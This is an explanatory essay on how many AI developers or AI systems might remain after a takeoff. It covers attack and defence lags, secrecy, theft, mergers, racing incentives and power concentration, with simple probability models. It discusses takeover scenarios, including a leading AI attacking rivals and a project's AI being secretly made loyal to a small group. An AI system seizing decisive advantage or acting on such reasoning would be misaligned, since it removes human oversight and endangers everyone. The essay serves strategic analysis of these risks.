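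With a lag of 10 months and a defence that takes one month, the leader wins if its attack takes no more than 11 months. If the lag and the defence were each two weeks, the attack would have to finish within a month. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculated the odds when these times are uncertain. With average times of 15 units for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, each with a spread of one to three units, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single winner is close to certain.

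Nobody knows these times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attackers to have the advantage in hacking when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds 95, that chance rises to 95%. A richer or more advanced defender can therefore gain more from AI than the attacker.

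Whether the leader would attack depends on what it could lose. If a successful attack is worth 1, peace 0.5 and a failed attack 0, a leader that maximises its expected gain attacks when its chance of success is above 50%. If the leader would lose little by failing, so that a failed attack was worth 0.45, it would attack when its chance was above about 9%. Credible retaliation could therefore keep several actors in existence even when the leader would probably win.

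More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat each of them in time while dividing its resources among them. If the outcomes were independent, a leader with a 90% chance of beating any one rival would have a 66% chance of beating all of four rivals. The outcomes might not be independent, since one method of attack could work on all four. An AI system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, because an unseen rival might attack first.

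### Many builders before anyone is safe

Bostrom and Kokotajlo were concerned that the leader might be too far ahead. In an essay for AI Impacts, Asya Bergal described the reverse, a world in which very many people can build dangerous AI before anyone can build it safely. She based this on the history of machine learning, in which large organisations led and smaller teams soon reproduced their results with far fewer resources. She also doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from a determined, well-funded thief.

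In her scenario, the deadline is when someone builds a safe system that can protect the world from unsafe ones. If that took three years from the first crossing, developers with a fixed budget and 1/73 of the leader's effective compute would have crossed the threshold by then. After five years, 1/1,300 would be enough. She adds that a safe system might come first but be unable to defend against what others build soon afterwards.

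The danger could rise quickly with the number of builders. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14% with three builders and 99.4% with 100.

Greater secrecy and the rising cost of research have since made Bergal's scenario less likely. But a single open-weight model past the threshold could still bring it about, because the scenario doesn't require everyone to train a model.

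More time between the first developer reaching the threshold and the capability spreading would help defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their best models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence, even with a better model. If so, a long lead for one careful developer would be valuable, although it could also give that developer a decisive advantage.

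### What could change the count during a takeoff

Lags calculated at the moment of the first crossing assume that the follower keeps progressing at the same pace. Meanwhile, the leader could use its AI to build better AI faster. Ord points to the generation time, which is how long one generation of AI takes to build the next. If it is three months, a follower 10 months behind is about three generations behind. If it falls to two weeks, the same follower is more than 20 behind. Ord also shows that growth can't head for infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time, which limits how far it can fall and gives followers some protection.

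The leader's advantage could also grow through ordinary business. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, models two competing economies. In the model, wider use of AI produces experience that improves it and income that pays for more chips, while competitors narrow the gap by copying what works. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, early leads sometimes faded and sometimes grew until one economy was 100 times as rich as the other.

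A simplified version of the model shows how little may separate these outcomes. It measures the gap as the logarithm of the ratio of incomes. If feedback exceeds copying by enough to widen the gap at 50% a year, compounded continuously, an economy that starts 10% richer than another becomes 100 times as rich in less than eight years. If copying exceeds feedback by the same amount, the gap halves every 17 months. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that it has little hope of stopping an intelligence explosion already under way. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people can deploy it reliably, so the simulations show possible outcomes but not their likelihood.

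#### Secrecy and theft

Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff, living on money from investors or a government while they kept their discoveries to themselves. This secrecy could greatly slow followers. Without any new methods, the follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute and a fixed budget takes 5.8 years to cross the threshold instead of 19 months. Its own research would shorten that, but the leader would have far more AI labour for the same kind of research.

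Secrecy may also get easier as AI systems replace staff. Bostrom noted that an AI has no disgruntled employees whom a competitor could hire or bribe. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up 10- or 100-fold just because research did, since people and institutions would still work at human speed. Soviet spies had access to the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

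Others expect leads to be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that an American lead would last, partly because AI gets cheaper so quickly. It cites a 280-fold fall in the price of using a model between November 2022 and October 2024. This is weak evidence about a takeoff, because companies were competing to sell those models and a leader in a takeoff might sell nothing. Espionage is a better reason to doubt that a lead would last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts believe it could make any advantage temporary.

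A thief who copied the leader's model on the day it crossed the threshold would cross it too, however small the thief's training budget. But the copy would immediately start to go out of date. If the leader then progressed at ten times today's pace, a six-month-old copy would be as far behind as a five-year-old model is today. To stay close, the thief would need to keep stealing newer models or have enough chips to continue the takeoff alone.

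#### Governments and mergers

Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and perhaps to steal or destroy foreign ones. Christiano similarly thought a dominant company was more likely to have its property confiscated than to take over everyone else's. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. In any of these cases, counting companies would give the wrong number of actors, because five American companies under the control of one government could be a single actor.

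A merger would also lengthen the lags. Together, the five developers in Epoch AI's estimate had 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI alone. If they pooled their chips with no loss of efficiency, a rival with a tenth of OpenAI's effective compute would have about 1/35 of the combined project's, and its lag would grow from 10 months to 16.

Followers could merge too. Two that each had half the leader's chips could match it if they also shared their methods. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than forming an ordinary trade alliance, because AI research depends on a few talented people working closely together. He also pointed out that a successful coalition is itself one project and could gain a decisive advantage.

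### More actors and the pressure to race

If several developers expect the first to cross the threshold to win everything, each has a reason to take risks with safety. An invented example shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose equally capable developers can each skip their safety tests. If only one skips them, it is certain to cross first but has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. To each developer, winning is worth 1, losing to a careful rival 0.5 and a catastrophe 0.

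Skipping the tests is then worth 0.7. If all n developers are careful, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and being careful is worth

1/n + 0.5 × (1 − 1/n) = 0.5 + 0.5/n

With two developers, the expected value of staying careful if the other does too is 0.75, so both have reason to stay careful. With three, it is 0.67, and each would rather skip the tests. If the developers disliked each other less, so that a careful rival's victory was worth 0.8 to them, staying careful would be better with any number of developers.

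Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice*. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Better information can too, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety.

Agreements are also easier with fewer parties. Two actors have one relationship to manage, while five have ten and twenty have 190. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group imagines the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research, according to a Lawfare interview with Kokotajlo. Sharing that kind of information makes things worse in the race model, where the teams have no agreement to keep, but under an agreement it would let each side check that the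 other was not speeding up.

Reducing the number of actors to two would not by itself prevent a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, taking into account the gap in capability, the winner's advantage and the risk of catastrophe. In some cases racing is the only stable outcome, because each state fears its rival's victory more than a shared disaster. In others, both would prefer a mutual pause, but each worries that the other would use the pause to win, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

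Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could also start a war. States can count missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so two states could each believe they were ahead. A state that feared being overtaken might strike first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race is dangerous because of the belief that drives it, which is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That belief gives each state every reason to stop a rival from building it first.

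### Fewer actors and the concentration of power

A single project would end the race between companies, but they would no longer act as a check on one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects for a merger of all Western efforts to build AI with general human-level ability. Its best guess, though very uncertain, is that the merger would do more harm than good by concentrating power.

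Competition between several projects pushes each one to sell its best systems, so the rest of society has access to them. A sole project could keep its best systems for itself. There would also be fewer experts outside the project able to notice if someone had secretly made its AI loyal to a small group, and the project would be closer to the government, which makes a coup easier. Its founders could include safeguards, such as letting other companies sell access to the model, but a powerful project could later drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its systems to survive.

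Forethought also doubts that merging would reduce racing as much as it seems to. Companies sometimes compete to be safer, for example by publishing safety research or exposing faults in each other's systems, and regulation could limit the worst shortcuts. Pooling chips would lengthen the American lead over China and could give the project time to slow down at a critical point. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, and pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult.

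The effect on theft is unclear for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get the best government security, but it would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it sooner and with more resources.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AI systems to one for a different reason. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If those chances are independent, five systems would give humanity a 41% chance of having at least one powerful ally, and humans might survive as part of a coalition. But developers use similar methods and copy each other, so their systems could easily fail in the same way. A war between the systems could also harm people on every side.

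Whether extra actors make the world safer depends on what a single bad one can do. Suppose each of five actors independently has a 90% chance of being trustworthy. At least one is almost certainly trustworthy, which is reassuring if one trustworthy actor can hold back the rest. But the chance that all five are trustworthy is only 59%, compared with 90% for a single actor. If one bad actor could cause a catastrophe before the others could respond, five would be more dangerous than one.
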